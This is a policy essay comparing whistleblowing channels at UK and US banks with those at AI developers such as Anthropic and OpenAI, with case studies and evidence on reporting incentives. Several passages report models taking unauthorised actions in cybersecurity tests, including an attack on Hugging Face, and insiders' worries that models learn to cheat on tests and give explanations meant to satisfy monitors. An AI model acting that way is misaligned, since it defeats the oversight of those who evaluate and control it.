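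Suppose the researcher who couldn't find her sabotage evaluation worked at a large UK bank instead. The bank's policy requires a test of every new loan-pricing model, and she discovers that it has launched one untested. The nominated officer handles suspected money laundering, so she would use the bank's whistleblowing channel. That channel has to meet the standards in *SYSC 18 Whistleblowing*, a chapter of the FCA's handbook that binds insurers and all but the smaller banks.

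Her complaint easily fits the definition of a "reportable concern" summarised in the *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The definition includes anything that UK whistleblowing law protects, any breach of the firm's own policies, and any behaviour likely to harm the firm's reputation or finances. Anyone can raise a concern, including people who don't work at the firm. She doesn't have to decide whether skipping the test broke a law or could hurt more than 50 people.

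Under SYSC 18 the bank must:

- accept reports by several methods, including anonymous ones;
- assess them and pass them on where appropriate, including to the regulators;
- record each concern, what the bank did about it and the outcome;
- take reasonable steps to stop anyone from victimising the reporter;
- train its UK staff, their managers and the people who run the channel;
- report to its board at least once a year on how well the channel works.

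A bank must tell the FCA promptly whenever it fights and loses an employment tribunal case over its treatment of a whistleblower. The regulator therefore learns about cases the bank would rather keep private, although the bank doesn't have to report cases it settles.

Each bank must appoint a whistleblowers' champion, who is responsible for overseeing the integrity, independence and effectiveness of the whole channel. If the bank has a non-executive director, meaning a board member who isn't one of its managers, the FCA expects a non-executive director to fill the role. The champion should have access to independent legal advice but needn't handle reports personally, unlike the nominated officer, who is responsible for what happens to a particular report.

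The rules on replies are weaker. The bank has to give our researcher feedback only where this is "feasible and appropriate", and the FCA sets no deadline, so she could wait months without the bank clearly breaking a rule.

A bank employee can go to a regulator instead of reporting internally, and the bank has to tell her so. Under the PRA's *Whistleblowing* rules, banks with average assets above £250 million must inform all workers that they may make protected disclosures directly to the PRA or the FCA. The FCA's *Accountability and Whistleblowing (No 2) Instrument 2017* previously required UK banks to make clear that staff needn't report internally first. The current version of that FCA rule names only the UK branches of overseas banks, so a UK bank's duty to tell staff about the regulators now comes mainly from the PRA's rule.

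Any settlement agreement the bank signs with her when she leaves must state clearly that she can still make protected disclosures. The bank also mustn't ask her to promise that she knows of nothing to disclose, because it could use that promise to find out what she might tell the regulator.

The FCA looks at how banks apply these rules. A&O Shearman's *UK Conduct Regulator Wants Improvements to Banks' Whistleblowing Arrangements* describes the FCA's November 2018 review of banks' procedures, training, annual reports and use of champions. If the FCA finds that a bank has harmed a whistleblower, it can question whether the bank and the staff involved are fit to work in finance.

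All of these duties fall on the bank. SYSC 18 neither requires the researcher to report the missing test nor releases her from any responsibility once she has.

### What a listed US company has to provide

American law is more specific about who receives a complaint. Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a listed company's audit committee to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and handling complaints about accounting and auditing. The procedures must let employees raise such concerns anonymously. Stock exchanges must refuse to list companies that don't comply.

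An audit committee is independent enough to be a good recipient of concerns, but this procedure covers a narrow range of subjects. At an American bank, our researcher could use it if the untested loan model might distort the accounts. Otherwise, she'd have to rely on whatever else the bank offered. The section binds any listed company, including Alphabet and Meta, but an AI safety concern would rarely be about accounting.

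Section 806 of the same Act bans retaliation against employees who report fraud or breaches of securities rules. The ban covers reports to a federal agency, to Congress or to a supervisor inside the company (*Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*, 2018).

In 2010 Congress added a second set of protections in the Dodd-Frank Act, which offers double back pay and lets employees go straight to court. Paul Somers tried to use them. According to Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Clarifies Whistleblower Under Dodd-Frank*, he told senior managers at Digital Realty Trust that his supervisor had eliminated internal controls in violation of Sarbanes-Oxley. He had not told anyone at the SEC when the company fired him shortly afterwards, in 2014.

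Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Ballotpedia's *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* explains that an SEC regulation had extended protection to people who told only their senior managers. A federal appeals court sided with Somers, who had reported only internally, partly because it thought the literal definition would narrow protection "to the point of absurdity" (quoted in Jackson & Campbell's *Court Reads Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Law Narrowly, Excludes Internal Whistleblower*). In February 2018 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The justices reasoned that Congress's "core objective" had been to get people to tell the SEC.

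Somers might have had a claim under Sarbanes-Oxley, but he hadn't first complained to the Department of Labor, as that Act requires before an employee can sue. Employees who report only internally therefore still have some protection under Sarbanes-Oxley, but they can't use the newer and stronger remedy under Dodd-Frank.

The ruling still gives employees a reason to avoid the internal channel. Goodwin's *U.S. Supreme Court Restricts Reach of Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Protections* (2018) predicted that some would now go directly to the SEC, though an SEC rule lets people who report internally first keep their place in line for a reward if they go to the SEC within 120 days. The ruling is especially awkward for the company lawyer who found the cancelled contract. The SEC requires her to report inside the company, but if the company fires her for it, Dodd-Frank won't protect her unless she had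 also reported to the SEC. California's SB 53 is better in this respect because it gives a covered employee the same protection whether she tells her manager or the Attorney General.

### Danske Bank ignores a warning

Danske Bank is Denmark's largest financial institution. Its Estonian branch had thousands of customers based outside Estonia, including many companies with hidden owners, and about €200 billion flowed through their accounts between 2007 and 2015. The bank commissioned an inquiry from the law firm Bruun & Hjejle, which said in its *Report on the Non-Resident Portfolio at Danske Bank's Estonian branch* (2018) that it expected a large part of the payments to prove suspicious.

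On 27 December 2013 an employee at the branch sent an email headed "Whistleblowing disclosure – knowingly dealing with criminals in Estonia Branch". The inquiry doesn't name him, but a Danish court order, Danmarks Domstole's *Kendelse om edition*, identifies him as Howard Wilkinson. He reported that a customer had filed false accounts with the UK's company register. He had already raised this inside the branch, and a colleague had responded by helping the customer replace them with new false accounts.

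Wilkinson sent the email to four people: a member of the Executive Board, which ran the bank, and employees in Baltic Banking, Group Compliance and Group Internal Audit. They were probably among the best recipients inside the company.

At first they responded well, quickly agreeing that auditors from outside Estonia should investigate. By 13 January the auditors had confirmed some of his claims. In February they visited the branch and found that they couldn't identify where the money came from or who ultimately owned the customers. An employee told them that the branch left owners unidentified because the information could cause problems for clients if the Russian authorities asked for it. After hearing this, the chief executive suggested that the bank consider stopping all new business immediately and winding down its existing business.

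The bank then set up a working group, which had to decide who should tell the regulators. On 10 February Group Compliance advised that there was no reason to tell them, because "we do not yet have any suspicion of money laundering". The clerk in our earlier example had to report a café owner on much weaker grounds. An email from April mentions an informal call to the Estonian regulator, but Bruun & Hjejle found no evidence that anyone at the bank made a report.

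In the spring the bank's lawyers hired outside consultants to investigate Wilkinson's allegations of misconduct, but two members of the Executive Board overturned that decision. The lawyers then asked Group Compliance to bring "this whistleblower matter to an end" and gave it a list of allegations that left out Wilkinson's claim that staff were colluding with customers. In June Compliance counted five allegations as true, two as still being checked, and seven as unverified or only partly verified, and it planned to do very little about those seven. By October Internal Audit nevertheless agreed with a statement that the bank had investigated everything.

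Money was presumably part of the reason, since the non-resident business made 90% of the Estonian branch's profit before tax, according to a May 2014 presentation. Danske closed that business only at the end of 2015, about two years after the email. By then the last bank clearing US dollars for the branch had pulled out, and the Estonian regulator had issued a highly critical report.

Wilkinson's report fits the definition of a stalled concern, even though many people worked on it. Danske resolved some of his allegations and passed none of them on to a regulator. It dropped others from the list without answering them. The bank's published figures wouldn't have alerted anyone either, because they showed only that its whistleblower system had received four cases in 2013 and that one, presumably his, was still under investigation.

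The board of directors also heard about the case in April 2014, but the case still failed. The directors had an audit report and an oral account of the steps managers were taking, but their meeting papers didn't include Wilkinson's own list of allegations. SB 53 improves on this in one way, by requiring large AI developers to share the disclosures themselves with their officers and directors every quarter. Executives will find it harder to drop an allegation if the directors can read the original.

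The Estonian regulator inspected the branch's business in 2007 and ordered improvements, and two years later it was satisfied that the branch had made them. The Danish FSA, Denmark's financial regulator, acknowledges in its account of the case that the first inspection found no problems on anything like the true scale. But when Estonian inspectors returned in the summer of 2014, they found that the branch had systematically taken on customers who showed the simplest and most common signs of suspicious activity. A Danske compliance employee called their summary "close to the worst I have ever read". If the inspectors had received Wilkinson's email, they might have known where to look six months earlier.

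The inquiry concluded that a number of employees had failed in their legal obligations to the bank, but that the chief executive, the chairman and the board had not. The chief executive resigned anyway, saying in a statement quoted in Compliance Matters' *Danske Bank's CEO resigns as bank publishes report on Estonian portfolio* that he had responsibility for what happened in the bank. The law firm didn't describe its work as impartial or fully independent, because it advised Danske on other matters. That is a reason for some caution about its clearing of the people who had hired it, though it doesn't make the conclusions wrong, and the firm was blunt about many others.

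### A chief executive hunts for a letter-writer

At Barclays the problem was that the chief executive, Jes Staley, wanted to know who had complained. On 21 June 2016 a board member received an anonymous letter, apparently from a shareholder, raising concerns about someone the bank had hired, his hiring process, and how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. On 24 June the bank received a similar letter, apparently from an employee.

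Staley thought the letters were malicious and came from outside the bank. On 28 June he told the bank's security team to find out who had written the first one. The next day, colleagues, including some in Compliance, advised him against this, and he called off the search. On 8 July Compliance told him that the allegations about recruitment seemed unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that Compliance no longer regarded the letter as whistleblowing, and he restarted the search without telling Compliance. According to WealthBriefing, the search soon ran out of leads.

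At Barclays, a specialist team within Compliance decided which reports counted as whistleblowing. The bank's policy barred anyone from trying to identify an anonymous reporter unless that team had found the allegations both false and malicious. UK rules had also required banks to appoint whistleblowers' champions since March of that year. Staley bypassed these safeguards by giving an order to a different department.

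In May 2018, while he was still chief executive, the FCA and the PRA fined him a total of £642,430 after a 30% discount for settling early. Each regulator set its penalty at 10% of his relevant annual income. They found that he had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but not that he had lacked integrity.

The regulators also imposed special requirements on Barclays until the end of 2020. The bank had to report to them every year on its whistleblowing cases, including any allegations against senior managers and any attempt to identify an anonymous reporter, and its champions had to attest personally that the system was sound. In December 2018 New York's financial regulator fined the bank another $15 million. It also arranged to oversee the bank's whistleblowing function, according to Bloomberg Law's *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower* (2018). City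 A.M.'s *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal* quotes the regulator's head as saying that Staley had created "an atmosphere in which employees might doubt that it was safe" to raise concerns.

The regulators could act against Staley even though he never found the author and so couldn't punish anyone. Acting against the head of an AI developer who ordered the same search would be much harder under SB 53. An unidentified employee would struggle to show retaliation. She might still argue that the company's anonymous process wasn't reasonable, but SB 53 gives no regulator the power to fine the executive personally or make him report any further search.

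### The channels side by side

The table compares the rules for a large UK bank with those for Anthropic and OpenAI. The two AI columns describe the rules for staff in California. For a researcher in Paris, the EU directive would also set deadlines for acknowledging a report and giving feedback.

| | Large UK bank | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | FCA and PRA rules | SB 53 for covered employees' anonymous channel; otherwise company policy | SB 53 for covered employees' anonymous channel; otherwise company policy |
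| Recipient | Whoever the bank chooses; at Barclays, a team in Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who doesn't answer to him; a board member can receive complaints about his conduct | Manager, HR, legal team, Compliance or an anonymous line; Compliance reviews safety concerns |
| Recipient's personal liability | Regulators can fine people who break conduct rules | None under SB 53 | None under SB 53 |
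| Board oversight | Annual report, and a champion who is normally a non-executive director | Quarterly updates | Quarterly disclosure under SB 53; Compliance can refer safety concerns to a board committee |
| Deadlines for replying | None | Monthly updates to covered employees who use the SB 53 channel | The same; for misconduct, also two business days to acknowledge and 30 days for news |
| Regulator's power to inspect the channel | Yes | None created by SB 53 | None created by SB 53 |
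| Route outside | FCA or PRA at any time | California's Attorney General or a federal authority at any time | California's Attorney General or a federal authority at any time |
| Penalty for failure | Fines on the bank and on individuals, and closer supervision | For retaliation, lawsuits and a state fine of up to $10,000 | For retaliation, lawsuits and a state fine of up to $10,000 |

AI developers' channels compare better with those of financial firms than one might expect. Their directors hear about reports four times as often as a bank's board must hear about its channel, and covered employees can count on a monthly email. Anthropic also gives its staff a named alternative to the main recipient, which SYSC 18 doesn't require.

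Banks do better in the rows on liability, inspection and penalties, which probably matter more. Danske's staff sent each other many updates, but for most of 2014 there was no one outside the bank who knew what Wilkinson had written and could ask what had been done about it. An AI developer could usefully appoint a whistleblowers' champion, but the champion would have no regulator to answer to.

### How far the comparison holds

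One objection to this comparison is that banks and AI developers ask their staff to report very different things. A bank clerk reports a legally defined suspicion about a customer the bank can do without, and the serious cases go to an expert agency. An AI researcher is often reporting on her own employer. She may think that a model will turn out to be dangerous, but her colleagues may disagree in good faith, and no agency has decades of experience in settling such disputes.

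This is a good objection to copying the nominated officer, but not to the rest of the comparison. Bank employees also report on their own employers, and SYSC 18 exists largely for such reports. The Barclays letters were about the chief executive. Wilkinson's email named a customer, but he was accusing his own bank of knowingly dealing with criminals, and its own staff had to judge the accusation. His managers had the same conflict of interest that an AI company's managers have when a researcher tells them their model isn't safe.

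If anything, the conflict is worse in AI. The Estonian branch was such a small part of Danske that the bank's directors later argued they couldn't have been expected to watch it closely, yet Danske still took two years to give it up. A developer that holds back its best model puts its main business at risk, and its competitors may not wait.

Disputed forecasts are harder to investigate than claims about documents. The auditors could confirm some of Wilkinson's claims in 17 days because those claims were about whether customers' paperwork was adequate. Nobody can check in the same way whether a model will deceive its users next year. An investigator used to looking for broken rules may find none and close the file, even though the danger is real.

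But many AI safety concerns can also be checked against documents, such as whether a company ran an evaluation or whether its published account of the results matches the logs. A bank-style channel, with records and an outside inspector, would suit these complaints well. Bank employees also raise concerns that rest on forecasts. An employee who warned in 2006 that her bank's mortgage investments would collapse was making a disputed prediction that she couldn't have proved at the time. Bank supervisors can test such a prediction against the bank's own data and its rivals' results. No public authority can yet do that for most predictions about AI models.

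Danske's Estonian branch also relied on outside banks to clear its dollar payments, and those banks had their own reasons to worry. One ended the relationship in 2013 over money-laundering concerns, months before Wilkinson wrote his email. The remaining one pulled out in 2015, and only then did the branch begin a proper run-off. These banks didn't need to see the internal reports, because the payments passed through their own systems. A cloud company that rents computers to an AI developer has much less reason to look at what the models are doing than these banks had to look at the payments, and it may be one of the developer's investors.

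## What has happened when AI employees raised concerns internally?

The leading AI developers don't publish figures on the safety reports their staff make. Outsiders learn about these reports mostly from lawsuits, journalists and people who gave up on the internal channel, so the channels may look worse than they are. If a company dealt well with 95 of 100 reports and the employees who made the other five went to the press, the public would hear only about those five.

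The public also doesn't hear about some failures, because some employees give up quietly after their concerns are dismissed. We can therefore learn from the known cases how reports go wrong, but not how often they do.

AIWI, the nonprofit that assessed Anthropic's and OpenAI's reporting policies, reviewed more than 70 cases from AI developers and other large technology companies and published 22. Six of these involve named people, and 16 involve insiders who spoke anonymously through journalists. All six named people tried internal channels first and then went outside, and in every case the company changed something. People who go public and achieve nothing are less likely to end up in such a collection, so these cases don't show that going outside always works. AIWI also worked from public information and didn't ask the companies for their side.

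### OpenAI decides not to call the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. According to the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026), she had described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought she might really attack someone and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police.

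OpenAI banned the account, but its leaders decided not to refer it to the police, concluding that it didn't meet the company's test of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until later. On 10 February 2026, about eight months after the first warning, she killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the shooting.

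It is still unclear who made the decision. According to a later summary by Fortune (2026), the dozen staff members themselves decided against alerting anyone, but according to the Journal, some of them wanted to and their leaders refused. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes 30 complaints filed that September by people who were at the school. They allege that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police and that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it was "absolutely false" that the head of that team had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators report to him.

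If the leaders gave staff the same explanation at the time that OpenAI later gave the Journal, they considered the concern and rejected it with a reason, rather than letting it stall. A deadline for feedback or a monthly update wouldn't have helped, because the problem was the test they applied. OpenAI set itself a much higher threshold than the suspicion on which the bank clerk and her officer have to act. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* points out that OpenAI's privacy terms let the company choose whether to give personal data to the authorities.

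There are respectable reasons to set a high bar for police referrals. OpenAI said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. It is also unclear whether a referral would have helped. The local police already knew Van Rootselaar, had visited her home several times over her mental health, and had temporarily removed guns from it. A warning from OpenAI might have made them look again, or they might have filed it without acting.

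OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referring accounts. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, it wrote that users can now meet its criteria without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that it would refer the same account today. It credited outside experts' advice for the change, so we can't tell whether the employees who lost the argument in June had any influence.

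In a letter sent in late February, about two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI said it had improved its criteria "several months ago", according to Global News. It therefore seems to have adopted a standard that would have sent the account to the police while there was still time, but not to have gone back to the accounts it had already considered. Osman (2026) reported that Solomon later asked OpenAI to go back over every message it had flagged in the past year. A company that changes its test for serious reports should probably reopen the ones it rejected under the old test. This is much easier if it has recorded its reasons, as UK banks are told to do.

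Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. The company has also lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. If the logs become public, people will be able to judge how clear the warning was.

OpenAI told outsiders sooner about the breach of a portal for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people. It learned of the breach in August 2026 and told the government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later. It isn't clear whether an employee's report played any part. An employee who knew about the breach during that time would only have needed to find out whether anyone had told the government, a simpler question than the one staff faced in the Tumbler Ridge case.

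### Microsoft sends an engineer to OpenAI

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, told his managers about a problem with Copilot Designer, the company's image generator. A prompt about abortion rights tended to produce demons and monsters, and prompts about car accidents produced sexualised images of women, according to AIWI's study of the case. Jones didn't work on Copilot, Windows Central notes, and like many employees who come across a danger, he wasn't on a safety team.

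Microsoft told him that the generator ran on DALL-E 3, an OpenAI model, and that he should take his concern to OpenAI. He did, through the channel it asked him to use, and got no reply. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model until it was safer. A manager told him that Microsoft's legal team demanded that he delete the letter, and he later wrote that he "reluctantly did" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

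Over three months Jones repeatedly urged Microsoft to take Copilot Designer out of public use, but by his account it refused. In March 2024 he wrote to the head of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers. He also took his concerns to a US Senate committee and the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft never withdrew the product, but AIWI reports that the company has since updated some of the safety features, which AIWI credits to Jones's decision to go public.

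Much of this story comes from Jones's own letters, and Microsoft's account may differ. Even so, the advice to go to OpenAI looks like a poor answer. Jones told the Associated Press that people who made images through ChatGPT wouldn't get the same harmful results, because the two companies added different safeguards to the same model. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem without OpenAI's help.

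Microsoft also left Jones to take the report to OpenAI himself, whereas the bank clerk can leave the next step to her officer. When two companies share responsibility for a model, an engineer could easily spend months going back and forth between them, and each could truthfully say that the other is responsible for part of the problem.

### Testers say a model feels "off"

In April 2025 OpenAI released a model even though some expert testers had flagged that its behaviour felt "off", according to CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits*. OpenAI later wrote that this "was the wrong call." The testers may not all have been employees, but their warning is a useful example because it was vague.

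A bank clerk doesn't have to report a vague feeling of unease. That makes sense for payments, where a few questions often settle the matter. But before a new AI model is released, the unease of someone who knows such models well may be the best evidence available. A channel that accepts only reports of violations, or of dangers the reporter can demonstrate, would miss it.

The same month, according to AIWI, insiders told journalists that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days, and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. They also described dangerous capabilities that testers had found only two months into what used to be a six-month testing period. Testers with only a few days might never have time to turn a suspicion into evidence.

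AIWI's collection includes four other cases in which someone raised a problem inside the company. They are weaker evidence about AI developers because two of the companies weren't primarily AI businesses at the time and one case concerns a search engine. Gebru's case is a dispute about publishing research rather than a safety report.

| Who | What worried them | What they did inside | What followed |
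|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | A secret plan for a censored search engine for China | Spent about a month asking for clarification | He resigned and campaigned against the project, which Google ended |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Risks of AI that she described in her research | Got her manager's approval to publish | Executives blocked publication and pushed her out; Google later reorganised its work on AI ethics |
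| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Safety, after an incident he had helped to prevent | Reported his concerns | Tesla put him under surveillance and sanctioned him; he won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains out of work |
| xAI's safety team | Exposure to child sexual abuse material | Raised it with the company | xAI didn't act on it |

Krupski's result shows the limits of retaliation protection. He won both his cases, but £10,000 is a small sum for someone who can't find a job.

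### When the companies paused

Companies have also slowed down when their staff were worried. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to growing concern of this kind.

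The pauses were also meant to give the companies time to investigate models that had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, including the attack on Hugging Face that same month. A sensible executive might have paused for that reason even if no employee had signed anything.

OpenAI's delay of its Astra model that summer is similar. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that there was "a lot of real concern internally" and that the Hugging Face attack had started a wider change in how the labs thought about safety. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. It isn't clear who asked for that delay.

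These are the best candidates for success, and they deserve some weight because a pause costs a developer a lot of money. But none is known to have started with a report to a hotline or a designated officer. The employees who signed the letter were protected by their numbers, and they were asking for action on a problem their managers could already see. The person who most needs a formal channel is a researcher who has neither advantage because she alone has noticed something odd in a model's transcripts.

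The pauses also had limits. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra.

### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He had spent three years working on how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He added that people who build AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Gambling with our lives*.

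It isn't known whether Coxon made a formal report first, so his resignation doesn't show that Anthropic's channel failed. He told the New York Times that his decision was "mostly a gradual emotional thing" (reprinted in the Irish Times). But one colleague wrote that "Jacob took the group chat public", so his colleagues had plainly been discussing the same fears.

Two current Anthropic employees then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

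According to Marks, companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If Marks is right, a better reporting channel might have done little for Coxon. A channel is good for bringing facts to people who don't have them, but Anthropic's senior staff already knew what Coxon was afraid of and disagreed with him about whether to keep going. A compliance team can investigate a missing test, but it would probably treat Coxon's complaint as a disagreement about strategy, and it can't do much about competitors.

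Open argument seems to have had more effect. After Coxon's post, employees of several developers urged their executives to pause. Altman told OpenAI's staff that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed with it. The resignation probably had something to do with the timing, although the Hugging Face attack had already worried people for two months.

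Altman's offer also depended on his competitors. According to the Irish Times, both companies were planning to sell shares to the public, and they feared that an agreement to slow down might break competition law. They also worried about Chinese developers catching up. No employee could remove these obstacles by arguing more forcefully.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, got a more definite result because he objected to something the company could change by itself. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. After the news site Vox investigated these agreements, OpenAI promised to drop them from its standard exit terms and to release most former employees from them, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. Kokotajlo then helped organise the Right to Warn letter, in which current and former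 employees asked for more freedom to speak about risks.

### Employees talk to Axios

More than two dozen sources chose to speak anonymously to a journalist for the Axios report of 24 November 2026. That is a lot for a news story, but their accounts can't show what most staff at two large companies think. Axios described them as familiar with internal discussions, which could also include people who don't work at either company.

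The sources had two main technical worries, according to Daily Sabah. One was that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat on them. The other was that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning and sometimes give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* adds that in some tests staff had found the systems difficult, or at times impossible, to control.

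Executives at both companies probably knew about these problems already, since the sources described a debate over whether to keep future models internal and whether to train new ones at all. Some employees feared that their leaders would put profits first. IBTimes UK notes that Axios didn't include a reply from executives to that particular charge. It is also unclear how many of the sources had formally reported their concerns before they spoke to a reporter.

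A leak like this can reach people an internal report never would. Representative Greg Casar responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees who are sounding the alarm." But the public learned too little to check the claims. A formal report could identify the model, the test and the person who approved the next step, and an investigator could ask for the records. A journalist has to leave out many of those details to protect her sources.

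An employee who took up Casar's suggestion would also have to give up her anonymity, and SB 53 might not protect her.

In February 2026, according to AIWI, insiders disclosed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team used it to compare leaked news stories with internal communications and work out which employees had seen the information. A similar tool could presumably also narrow down who wrote an anonymous internal report, if only a few people knew what was in it. Looking for a leaker is different from looking for someone who used the hotline, and a company has good reasons to protect its trade secrets, but employees who hear about the tool may reasonably wonder how anonymous the hotline is.

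## Do safe harbours bring in more reports, and better ones?

An employee who doubts that the hotline is anonymous may say nothing. A company or legislature that wants to hear from her can protect her job, pay her, promise not to punish her for her own mistakes, or threaten to penalize her for staying silent. There is reasonable evidence that such incentives change how much people report. The evidence that they bring in better reports is much weaker, and nearly all of it comes from outside AI.

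### Immunity for pilots

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

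The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Since April 1976 anyone, including pilots, controllers and mechanics, has been able to tell NASA about hazards, even ones they caused. NASA has no power to punish them, and its analysts remove names and other identifying details before sharing what they learn.

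Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs above the altitude she was cleared for. This breaks FAA rules, and she could be fined or lose her licence for a while. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record a violation, but it won't fine or suspend her if all of these are true:

- she broke the rule inadvertently;
- the incident didn't involve a crime, an accident, or evidence that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly;
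- the FAA hasn't found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA stamps the part of the form with the reporter's name and returns it as proof that the report was filed, normally without keeping a copy. The FAA promises not to use the report against the reporter, although it can still act on information from someone else. NASA passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached.

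The programme gives the reporter immunity for her own error, but under FAA guidance it doesn't discharge anyone's responsibility to make reports that other rules require.

NASA's aviation safety reporting system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has collected over 2.3 million. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, notes that pilots often file to get the waiver of penalties, so immunity probably attracts reports. But the system also offers confidentiality and an independent recipient, and we can't tell from the totals how many reports came in because of the waiver alone. To estimate that, we would need to compare these pilots with a similar group who had everything except the waiver.

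The number of reports also doesn't measure how safe flying is. In February 2026 airline and air-taxi pilots sent NASA 4,695 reports and mechanics sent 260, but this doesn't show that mechanics make fewer mistakes. A decline is just as hard to interpret. The aviation news service AIN (2025) describes a separate programme run by the Air Charter Safety Foundation, in which monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June while regulatory violations fell from six to none. The foundation thought that safety might have improved, or that fewer people were bothering to report. An AI developer should consider both explanations if its hotline receives fewer reports.

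NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to their own alert may still be useful, since twenty pilots might complain about the same confusing runway sign and NASA would need to send only one alert. NASA also credits the reports with considerable influence on a 1981 rule against distracting crews at critical points in a flight. But it accepts that no one can know how many accidents it has prevented.

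### Duties, protection and money

Experiments can compare incentives more directly by varying them. In *The incentives matrix*, Feldman and Lobel (2010) used a series of survey experiments on a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees to compare monetary rewards, legal protection, a duty to report, and liability.

Feldman and Lobel found, surprisingly, that offering money sometimes led to less reporting. One explanation is crowding out, in which payment displaces a person's wish to do the right thing. An employee who would warn the public for free may not want her colleagues to think she did it for the money. Feldman and Lobel also found differences between men and women, so one incentive may not suit everyone on a team.

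They also discuss a "holier-than-thou" effect, people's tendency to think themselves more ethical than others. This could mislead the people who design reporting channels. An executive might assume that he would report out of conscience but that his staff need a bonus, and then choose an incentive that discourages them from reporting.

The advantage of the experiments is that researchers can change the legal rule while keeping the rest of the situation the same. Their weakness is that participants answer a survey without facing the consequences of reporting, so an employee who says that a duty would make her report might not do so at work.

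*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes a field experiment in which Fiorin asked employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. He randomly varied whether they were paid for reporting an absence and whether they had reason to think a report would have consequences. Among those who had seen examples of the penalties absentees might face, 15% reported a colleague without being paid. Fiorin found that payment could backfire, because people disliked earning money by harming somebody else.

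Other evidence favours rewards. Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, ran a laboratory experiment about lawbreaking that helps a firm at the public's expense. Rewards made participants significantly more likely to report and did little to crowd out their other motives. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, observe that false reports, a common worry about rewards, haven't been a major problem for several American programmes.

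The two experiments' results may differ because reporting affected different people. In the ministry a report could cost a colleague his pay, while in the laboratory it protected the public. An AI researcher who warns about a model may protect strangers but also delay a launch that her friends have worked on for a year and whose success would raise the value of their shares. A reward might help her cope with losing her job, but it could also make her feel worse about reporting, and neither experiment shows which effect would be larger.

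### Hotlines and lawsuits

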